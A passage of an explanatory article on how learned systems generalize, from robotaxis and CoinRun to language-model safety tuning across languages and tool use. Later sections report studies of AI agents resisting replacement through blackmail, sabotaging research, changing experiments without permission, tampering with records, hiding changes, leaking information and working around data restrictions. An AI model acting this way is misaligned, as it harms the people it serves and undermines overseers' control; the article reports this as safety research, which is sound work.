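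*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a camera-based driving model a library of example situations paired with human driving paths, to make it more robust. For a new scene, RoCA infers a path from the most similar examples and estimates its own uncertainty, which is high when no example is close. Researchers can use this estimate to choose which local recordings are most useful to train on. Yasarla and colleagues report that adapting a model this way works significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning. The estimate might also help a car recognize an unfamiliar scene, but RoCA uses it for training, not to decide when a car should stop.

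Some skills may depend more on the type of situation than on the city. *Dash2Sim* (2026) fine-tuned a model on roadwork scenes from Los Angeles, and its predictions improved in most of 17 test cities, including some that were not in the fine-tuning data. This suggests that a company can improve how its cars handle roadworks in many cities by collecting examples in one city. However, the test scored predicted paths, so it doesn't show that a car would stay out of a closed lane.

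### Wayve's large model on public roads

The British company Wayve has the broadest public evidence that a large model can drive in new cities without local training. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities in 90 days across Europe, North America and Asia, without retraining or detailed maps. Wayve (2026) said that by February 2026 it had driven zero-shot in over 500 cities within a year.

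Only about 13 of the first 90 cities (14%) were zero-shot in the strict sense that Wayve had no earlier data from them. For another 47%, it had a little data from carmakers or other partners, and it had already tested in most of the rest. Wayve had also trained the model on drives in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so many of the new cities probably resembled places in its training data.

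Wayve's move from Britain to the United States was a harder test. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model did worse at first, then improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data. After 500 hours, it performed about as well as it had in Britain. Wang and colleagues conclude from Wayve's results that large models can drive without local training data in cities similar to those they were trained on, but need local demonstrations where traffic is distinctly different.

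Wayve's drives show that one model can handle real roads in many places with a person ready to take over. They don't show how safe the model would be without that person, because the company's account of more than 10,000 supervised hours doesn't include how often the person intervened. A model could complete the same tour whether it needed help every ten minutes or every thousand hours.

### Why the commercial record shows no such drop

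Waymo's injury-crash rate is only 1.7 times as high in its worst published city as in its best, while SparseDrive's collision rate rose at least tenfold. One reason is that Waymo's fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles in many cities, whereas SparseDrive learned from part of a public dataset, and Wang and colleagues' original policy learned from eight hours of driving in one city. Training in several cities may help even when the test city is not among them. In *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), fine-tuning a planner on three other cities reduced its sideways error in Singapore by 35%, although the remaining error, 5.6 metres, is still more than the width of a traffic lane.

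Research tests also count failures that a crash record leaves out. A simulated car fails if it doesn't reach its goal within nine seconds, even if it is waiting safely behind a parked van. On a real street, it could take another minute and nobody would record a failure. In the tests, the model also gets no help from remote staff and can't avoid difficult roads or bad weather.

Local preparation may be the most important difference between the Boston policy's results and Waymo's public figures. Researchers tested the policy before it had practised on Singapore's map, whereas Waymo's figures come from a service already adjusted to each city. Someone who saw only NOMAD's final score of about 90%, after practice on that map, might likewise conclude that moving to Singapore had hardly mattered.

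The research is therefore most relevant to an operator that plans to skip local preparation. It suggests testing the model first on unfamiliar road layouts and in places that look different from the city where it was trained, though it can't be used to estimate a crash rate.

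## Memorized cases and learned rules

To find out whether a system has memorized or generalized, testers have to change something that stayed the same throughout its training. New cases from the training environment can reveal that a system only memorized its training cases, but not that it learned a rule that works only in that environment, because the rule gives the right answers there.

### Networks that fit random labels

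According to classical theory, a model generalizes because it is too simple, or too restrained during training, to memorize its data, so it has to find patterns. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can't explain the success of neural networks. The researchers randomly labeled a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". Because the labels had no connection to the pictures, a network could score well only by memorizing them.

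One of their networks, Inception, matched the labels on 100% of its training pictures, whether those labels were true or random. On new pictures, it was right 86% of the time after training on true labels and 10% after training on random ones, no better than guessing. A larger version matched 95% of the random labels on about a million pictures in 1,000 categories. The network, its settings and its training score were much the same with true and random labels, so only the results on new pictures showed whether it had generalized.

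When Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the labels, the networks memorized the false ones and still learned from the true ones. Accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A single model can therefore combine learned rules with memorized cases, as driving models and chatbots probably do.

Standard techniques for discouraging memorization raised accuracy on new pictures by a few percentage points, but the networks also generalized without them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that networks generalize so well when they can fit any data.

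### How much language models memorize

It is harder to identify memorization in a language model, because a model may produce a sentence from its training data without having stored it. For example, it can give the right answer to a sum it has never encountered. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model, which is larger and has learned from much more text. The reference stands in for general knowledge of the language. For a text *x*,

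memorized bits = log₂(p_model(x) / p_reference(x)), or zero if this is negative

Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰ and the other model gives it 1 in 2¹⁰. The other model has then memorized 30 bits about that sentence. If both models give it the same probability, general knowledge is enough to predict it, and nothing counts as memorized.

To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model). On real text, models memorized until they reached capacity. With more text, they memorized less and began to rely on general patterns.

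At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text takes up about 7,000 gigabytes. Even with the text compressed, the model can't have memorized most of it, so it has to generalize during pretraining.

Safety tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so it may not force a model to learn general rules. Suppose a safety-tuning set has 100,000 examples, each with 1,000 bits that the model couldn't have predicted. Memorizing all of them would take about 0.3% of the model's capacity. Pretraining will already have used much of that capacity, but the model will probably still have room to memorize the examples instead of learning the principle behind them.

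*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach in 96 training runs with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter, rather than 3.6. The two studies used different models and tasks, and both figures measure what the models stored, which may be less than the most they could store. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the imagined safety-tuning set would need less than 2% of the model's capacity.

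### Unseen levels of a video game

The number of different environments in training strongly affects how well a system copes with new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game they designed. The player is an agent, a program that learns by trial and error. It starts at the left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is its only reward. Software can generate a practically endless supply of levels.

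Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for the same number of steps, on either 100 to 16,000 levels or an unlimited supply. They then tested the agents on new levels without further training. The table shows the success rates for a small network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
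|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Among the small networks, the agent that did best on its training levels did worst on new ones, so training results were a poor basis for choosing an agent to use on new levels.

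The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels before its score on new levels came within two points of its training score. In a maze game, however, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap didn't close until around 128,000 mazes. The number of environments needed therefore depends on the task and the network. A CoinRun level is also more like a street than a city, so a robotaxi company can't use these results to work out how many cities it needs.

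### More data or more varied data

Research on language models since 2025 mostly finds that new kinds of environment help more than extra data from familiar ones. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 50 other environments. Each environment generates problems and checks the answers automatically. A single environment can produce unlimited problems, so the models trained on one were not short of data. More problems from the same environment were not enough to improve their general reasoning, but adding environments helped.

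*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how different kinds of variety affect models that use tools. The steepest gains came from adding distinct "worlds", such as new code repositories, apps or websites. In software engineering, the scaling exponent was 0.44 for new worlds, 0.28 for structural variants of the same world, and 0.07 for new content in an unchanged structure. In an ordinary power law with these exponents, doubling the number of worlds would cut the remaining error by 26%, compared with 5% for doubling the content.

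A smaller training set can also beat a larger one if it is more varied. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four types of task. The more varied set gave better results on mathematics, which neither set covered. But one set was real and the other artificial, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

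The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes that adding environments brings steady gains, but that the gains soon level off if the environments are too alike.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "more environments" to mean more recordings of the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, or new worlds with different rules. For a robotaxi company, these might be another million miles on the usual Phoenix streets, new destinations in Phoenix, and a first winter in Denver. Only the winter would do much to prepare the cars for Minneapolis. Similarly, extra practice in Boston couldn't replace practice on Singapore's map for the Boston driving policy described earlier.

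### The agent that ran past the coin

In the new levels that Cobbe and colleagues used as a test, the coin was still always at the far right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin in that position, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end, but they generally ran past the coin.

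The agents had learned to go right. On every training level, going right earned the same reward as going to the coin, so training did not favor either behavior. Testing the agents on any number of levels with the coin at the right would not have exposed the problem.

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something its designers did not intend. "Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent wants anything. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new setting and its actions fit the pursuit of some other objective better than they fit a fixed routine. They tested this definition in a small grid world and acknowledge that the calculation it requires quickly becomes impractical in larger ones.

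Other experiments produced the same kind of failure. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went for the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained where keys were scarce and chests plentiful. Researchers then changed only the proportions, making keys plentiful, and the agents went on collecting keys they didn't need before opening the last chests.

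An agent that loses its skill and gets stuck at the first obstacle can do only limited damage, and its failure is easy to notice. A skilled agent with the wrong aim is more dangerous because it can cause much greater harm and may look as if it is working well. The Waymo that steered neatly around a stopped school bus in Atlanta failed in a similar way, whatever the cause in its software. A language model might also learn to write refusals instead of to avoid harm, because in chat the two nearly always go together.

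Success rates can hide the problem too. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that happened to be on its way rather than seeking them out.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the original result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. A little variety isn't always enough, though. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the corner of a maze, the agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. Designers also have to know what to vary. The coin's fixed position is obvious in hindsight,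 but a city or a set of chats has thousands of features that never change, and few are as easy to spot.

### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

In the safety tuning described earlier, copying example answers is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and earning rewards for good answers is a form of reinforcement learning (RL). Chu, Zhai and colleagues tested which transfers better in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025).

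Chu and colleagues gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computing. In one task, the model played a card game where it had to combine four cards to make 24. In the other, it navigated real streets by following written directions. After training, the researchers changed either the rules or what the model saw.

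| What changed after training | What the score counts | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10 (text) | Games won | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| The same change (pictures of cards) | Games won | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| "Left" and "right" instead of compass directions (text) | Correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| The same change (street photographs) | Correct steps | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
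| Red cards instead of black | Games won | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Cities around the world instead of New York | Routes completed | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved the score after every change, and SFT lowered it. In one case the score fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT, even though the prompt stated the new rule and the model had followed it fairly well before the extra training.

The city test resembles a robotaxi expansion, but it was very small. The model trained on 1,000 New York routes and then attempted 18 routes in nine cities, including Milan, Lagos and Hong Kong. Two of the 18 were New York routes it had not trained on. The table's scores correspond to 3 completed routes before further training, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL. With so few routes, the true success rate after RL could be from about 52% to 94%, and the apparent decline after SFT amounts to one route. The difference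 between 14 routes after RL and 2 after SFT is still too large to attribute to chance.

Single-step accuracy can also overstate how well a model completes whole tasks. When the directions changed and the model worked from street photographs, it chose the right action 45% of the time after RL, but it completed at most 1% of routes after either kind of training.

Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and corrections. It still transferred badly, and they attributed the memorization to SFT itself rather than to its data. Later papers dispute this conclusion more than the results.

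### What the replies found

Training on prompts that never vary explains part of the failure. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In training, the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt gave the moves new names, such as numbers, the SFT models solved none of the puzzles.

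To find out why, Lin and colleagues then gave a model the new names but scored it as if the old ones still applied. It solved 93% of the puzzles. The model could still play, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

One remedy they tried was to vary the prompts, by giving the moves random names or changing the values of the face cards. The other was to train on worked reasoning instead of answers alone. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

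| Training | Familiar Sokoban puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grid with two boxes | Card game with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT with varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT with worked reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT with both | 100% | 97–100% | 40% | 89% |
| RL | 90% | 55–76% | 10% | 80% |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles or with the card rule that Chu and colleagues had used. For the card rule, nearly all the improvement came from worked reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise notes that the original study had trained without long worked reasoning. So unvarying prompts can't be the whole explanation.

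The comparison isn't entirely between SFT and RL, because the worked reasoning came from a model that had been trained with RL on the same tasks. It may also understate how well RL can perform, since RL with a Llama model reached only 43% even on familiar puzzles.

Other researchers found that SFT transfers at first, but less so as training continues. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that accuracy outside the training setting peaked early in SFT, for example a fifth of the way through, and then declined while accuracy in the training setting kept rising. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reproduced the advantage of RL over fully trained SFT models, but always found an earlier version of the SFT model that beat RL. In these experiments, RL mostly restored an ability that too much SFT had damaged. Finding the best early version requires testing outside the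 training setting, because a developer who tested only within it would keep training and choose a later version that transfers worse.

RL also had more data than SFT. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse when it had one correct answer per problem, but RL had used eight attempts at each. When SFT received as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000, it did nearly as well as RL. With all 138,000 attempts, including wrong ones, it did about as well. SFT did better than RL when its answers came from a suitable mixture of sources, but the best mixture took 90% of them from the RL-trained model, so RL still contributed a great deal.

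Larger training sets helped partly because they included more of the rare ways to solve a problem. Hou and colleagues had another language model label the methods in each answer, and it identified 138 methods in total. Models trained on more answers used the rare methods more often in the new tasks and solved more problems with them.

The claim that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is therefore too simple. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also finds that combining the two methods helps in some conditions and hurts in others. What the training data covers and when training stops can matter as much as the method. If a developer says it used RL for safety tuning, that is weak evidence that the safety will transfer.

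### Why rare cases need memorizing

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that accurate learning requires memorization when rare cases make up much of the data. A category such as "bird" contains many smaller groups, like one species photographed from below. A few of these groups are common and many are rare, so a training set will include some of them only once.

Suppose a training set has *n* cases and one of them is the only example of its group. Remembering that example will help with later members of the group if the group makes up about 1/*n* of all cases in the world, but it is useless if the example is an outlier that will never recur. A learner can't tell which is true from a single example. If it ignores all such examples, it will miss many groups that do recur, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize them all.

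Feldman gives an example with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training cases. The most common group is twice as frequent as the second, three times as frequent as the third, and so on. About 17% of the training cases are then the only ones from their group. The best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that doesn't memorize these single cases has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

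He also defines what it means to memorize a case:

memorization = P(right answer after training with the case) − P(right answer after training without it)

If a model is right 95% of the time with a case in its training data and 20% without it, the score is the difference, 0.75, and the model has largely memorized that case. An operator could test a whole type of situation the same way, by training one driving model with all its recordings of flooded roads and another with none, then testing both on floods. If only the model trained with the recordings stops, it depends on having seen floods in training and hasn't learned a general rule about water.

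Training methods that protect privacy provide some evidence for Feldman's argument, because they limit how much a model can learn from any one case. In results he cites, such a method reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. He argues that accuracy falls more for rare groups.

His proof assumes that a learner can't work out the rare cases from the common ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can handle new combinations of rare things it has memorized. A car that had memorized a few flooded roads and a few closed lanes might then cope with a flooded, closed lane, but this ability wouldn't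 help it with a type of hazard it had never met.

Hou and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified language model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model transfers well to problems that need a method common in its training data, but it has at most a 50% chance of correctly answering a problem that needs a sufficiently rare method.

### How a stable average can hide worse rare cases

If a system uses learned rules for common situations but handles rare ones reliably only when its training covered them, it can have about the same overall failure rate in a new setting while becoming much less safe in rare situations. Suppose 10 in every million situations are rare in both the home and new settings, but the kinds of rare situation differ. Training covered nine of the ten at home and four of the ten in the new setting. The system fails in 1% of the rare situations its training covered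 and in half of those it didn't. In common situations, it fails 20 times per million in both settings. Its total failures therefore rise from about 20.6 per million at home to 23 in the new setting, while its failures in rare situations rise from about 0.6 to 3.

| Per million situations | Home setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in common situations | 20 | 20 |
| Rare situations covered in training | 9 | 4 |
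| Rare situations not covered | 1 | 6 |
| Failures in rare situations | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| All failures | 20.6 | 23.0 |

The overall failure rate rises by 12%, but failures in rare situations become five times as common. If most of the common failures are scrapes and many of the rare ones are serious, the new setting is far more dangerous than the 12% rise suggests. Waymo's record partly fits this pattern, since its injury rates are similar across cities but its cars have failed around school buses and floods. Its published figures can't show whether coverage is the reason.

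An operator watching only the total would need about 28 million situations in the new setting for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, even if it knew the home rate exactly. Testing rare situations directly is much faster. The system would fail in about 30 of 100 rare situations typical of the new setting, compared with about 6 of 100 typical of home. The test situations have to come from the new setting, because most of those chosen at home would be of kinds the training had already covered.

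## Language models outside the settings of their safety tuning

Safety tuning now seems to carry over much better to new languages than from chat to tool use. Tuning models in some languages also made harmful answers much rarer in most of the languages left out of the tuning. But a model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still comply when it has tools, and newer models that pass one agentic test still fail others.

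### Ability without safety

In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed a general explanation for such gaps. Pretraining gives a language model abilities in far more settings than safety tuning covers, so in some settings the model can do harm but hasn't been trained to avoid it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates this hypothesis and attributes the mismatch to the limited data in safety tuning, which a model can fit too closely. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that a model could memorize a whole safety-tuning set using less than 2% of its capacity.

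If the hypothesis is right, a model gives harmful answers only where it is able to and its safety tuning doesn't carry over. A model that can barely write Zulu can't give an answer in Zulu that would help someone do harm, so it may look safe in that language until a later version learns it better. A low failure rate is therefore evidence of safety only in settings where the model is competent.

Safe behaviour may also be harder to generalize than unsafe behaviour, even with equal training. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) describes programs trained to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in simulated drone flights and in customer-management work by language models. The programs imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but imitating the safe teacher on new tasks was considerably harder. This may be because safe actions depend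 on hazards, which differ from task to task.

### New languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) cites four studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that models that had learned safety mainly in English gave harmful answers more often in other languages, especially those with little training data. The mismatch hypothesis explains this well, because pretraining had taught the models many languages but most of their examples of refusal were in English.

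Recent results are less uniform. Neuwinger and colleagues gave open models 200 harmful requests in English and in 59 other languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers in English but gave them 13.7% of the time on average in the other languages. Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers more often in English (13.0%) than in the other languages (5.3%), and Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both. An English score can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in other languages.

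Neuwinger and colleagues tested transfer directly by giving three smaller models further safety tuning in English and 43 other languages. They then tested the models in those 43 languages and in 16 others that the new tuning had left out. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

| Model | 43 trained languages, before | 43 trained languages, after | 16 held-out languages, before | 16 held-out languages, after |
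|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |

Models that had only memorized refusals in each training language would not have improved this much in the held-out ones. However, some of the held-out languages are easy tests because the training set includes a close relative, such as Croatian for Bosnian or Spanish for Catalan. Basque and Georgian are harder tests because they are unrelated to any of the training languages. Tuning reduced Apertus's rate of harmful answers from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and from 13.7% to 1.3% in Georgian.

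Apertus did much worse than the average in two held-out languages. Its rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, while the other 14 held-out languages averaged 1.4% after tuning. The training set included Swahili, which belongs to the same family as Zulu, so a lack of related training languages doesn't explain the Zulu result. Apertus may be too weak in Zulu for its safety tuning to take effect there.

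Olmo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, one of the languages it trained on. This may be because its Amharic was too poor for a usable harmful answer until the extra training improved it. In that case, the low starting rate reflected a lack of ability, as the mismatch hypothesis would predict.

After tuning, Olmo also refused 19.8% of harmless requests in languages other than English, up from 2.7%. Part of its improvement may therefore come from refusing more requests of all kinds. Llama's rate rose only slightly, from 4.5% to 5.3%, and Apertus's fell from 10.3% to 6.3%.

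Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, found that training in only six languages (Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali) carried over to four others. They used two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The training rewarded a model when its answer agreed with the safety judgement in its reasoning, whether or not the answer itself was safe.

| Held-out language | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Gemma4-12B, before | Gemma4-12B, after |
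|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62.9% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Javanese | 12.7% | 0.6% | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Bulgarian | 11.8% | 1.0% | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Vietnamese | 6.7% | 2.2% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

Harmful answers became rarer in all eight cases, but by very different amounts. Qwen's average rate fell from 23.5% to 1.3%, and more than half of that drop came from Swahili. In Javanese, Gemma gave seven fewer harmful answers out of 315, which could be chance.

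### The same request with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* tested how well a model's refusals in chat predict what it will do with tools. Each model received 384 harmful requests in two matched forms, one in chat and one with tools, and a program checked its tool calls for forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected patient data. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Requests refused in chat | Forbidden tool calls, where it had refused in chat | Forbidden tool calls, where it had not refused in chat |
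|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat made a forbidden tool call less likely in every model, so some safety carried over. For Qwen, however, the chance fell only from 62% to 52%. An operator who chose Qwen for its high refusal rate in chat would have picked the model that did worst with tools.

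Command R did well partly because it rarely used tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A version better at using tools might therefore do more harm.

*Behavior Beyond Text* also tested whether safety instructions would keep models from making forbidden calls on requests they had refused in chat. Compared with neutral instructions, they reduced the rate of these calls from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. Safety instructions can help a great deal, but an operator has to test them on the particular model.

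Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text can also affect its tool use. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. Three combinations of model and training recipe then made fewer tool calls for harmful requests and still handled the harmless ones. Other models stopped using tools for harmless requests, and one produced a stream of repeated tool-call text. The pilot trained each combination only once, so it shows that transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

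### Claude 4 and the blackmail test

The best-known failure in an agentic setting came from a test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an early version described by Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In later tests, the model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

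*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's longer account, attributes the behaviour largely to a gap in safety tuning. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety tuning consisted of chat without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. Kutasov and colleagues argue that in situations safety tuning doesn't cover well enough, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. The pretraining data probably included many science-fiction stories in which an AI behaves badly.

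Anthropic also considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. If it had, misbehaviour should have risen when Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model. Instead, it fell slightly and soon levelled off. This supports the view that chat training did little to change behaviour in the agentic test, though a scaled-down run may not reproduce all the effects of Claude 4's training.

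In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model had tied its safe behaviour to the character of Claude. The name probably rarely changed in safety tuning, so the model may have come to rely on it, as the CoinRun agent relied on the coin's fixed position.

The test behind the 96% figure had no matching chat version, so the figure doesn't measure how much safety Claude lost between chat and tool use. It is also the highest rate for one model in a scenario designed to elicit harmful behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic has since broadened its safety training and reports no blackmail in the blackmail test from Claude Haiku 4.5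 onwards. However, it had trained Haiku 4.5 on very similar scenarios.

### Harm from legitimate requests

Most of these tests use harmful requests or strong temptations, but an agent can also do damage while carrying out an ordinary instruction. Plaut studied this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate, such as freeing disk space or sending firefighters to a burning building. Another language model scores the agent's safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

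Plaut started with four open models that their developers had already safety-tuned. Their safety scores were only 1.39 to 1.74, while helpfulness scores were 2.17 to 2.69. The models typically acted at the first opportunity instead of checking what the right action was. In one task, a user asked for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient but didn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote an existing order. Chat safety tuning mainly teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which didn't help here because the request was reasonable.

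Plaut then trained the models to prefer safer records of agents at work over less safe ones. He trained on half of the tasks, tested on the other half, and scored the results with a different model from the one that had rated the training data. Safety improved greatly, and in the metformin task Qwen now asked the user for the dose. This is good evidence that agent-specific training generalizes to new tasks of the same broad kind.

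He next trained the safer models to be more helpful, as a business might do when adapting a model to its own work. To measure how much of the safety gain survived, he compared them with models trained only for helpfulness:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Suppose a model's safety score is 1.0 after helpfulness training only, 2.5 after safety training only, and 2.26 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Persistence is then 1.26/1.5, or 84%. The actual average over the four models was also 84%, with individual results ranging from 64% to 105%. When Plaut reversed the order, only 4–11% of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training.

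This result is encouraging because earlier studies of chat models found that even harmless further training can make them less safe. But Plaut acknowledges that his helpfulness training may have been ineffective, which would make it a weak test of whether safety lasts. He also used only one benchmark and one training method, on models far from the state of the art. Not every model scores poorly without his training, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.62 for safety.

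### Newer models in summer 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in other fictional workplaces. In one, managers at an AI company had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. In another, a founder who was closing his start-up wanted to hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, an AI company was about to publish a misleading safety result. The table shows, for eight of the models, how many runs out of 20 involved changing the experiment without permission, tampering with the start-up's records or leaking confidential information.

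| Model | Changed the experiment | Tampered with records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 17 | 0 |

Good behavior in one scenario did not reliably predict good behavior in the others. Grok changed the experiment least often of these models but tampered with the records in nearly every run. Sonnet never tampered with the records but changed the experiment in more than half of its runs. Models usually told the team about changes to the experiment, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its changes in 11 runs.

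Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so their counts don't estimate how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. They also adjusted some scenarios to particular models, so a low count may mean only that they didn't find a version that would make that model fail. Even without this problem, zero failures in 20 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

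Failures also occur outside fictional tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

### Why languages are the easier step

If a model should refuse a request in English, it should usually refuse the same request in Georgian. Pretraining has already taught the model much about how the two versions correspond, so a safety rule learned in one language can carry over to the other. Local customs and laws can change the right response, but most of the requests in these tests are harmful anywhere.

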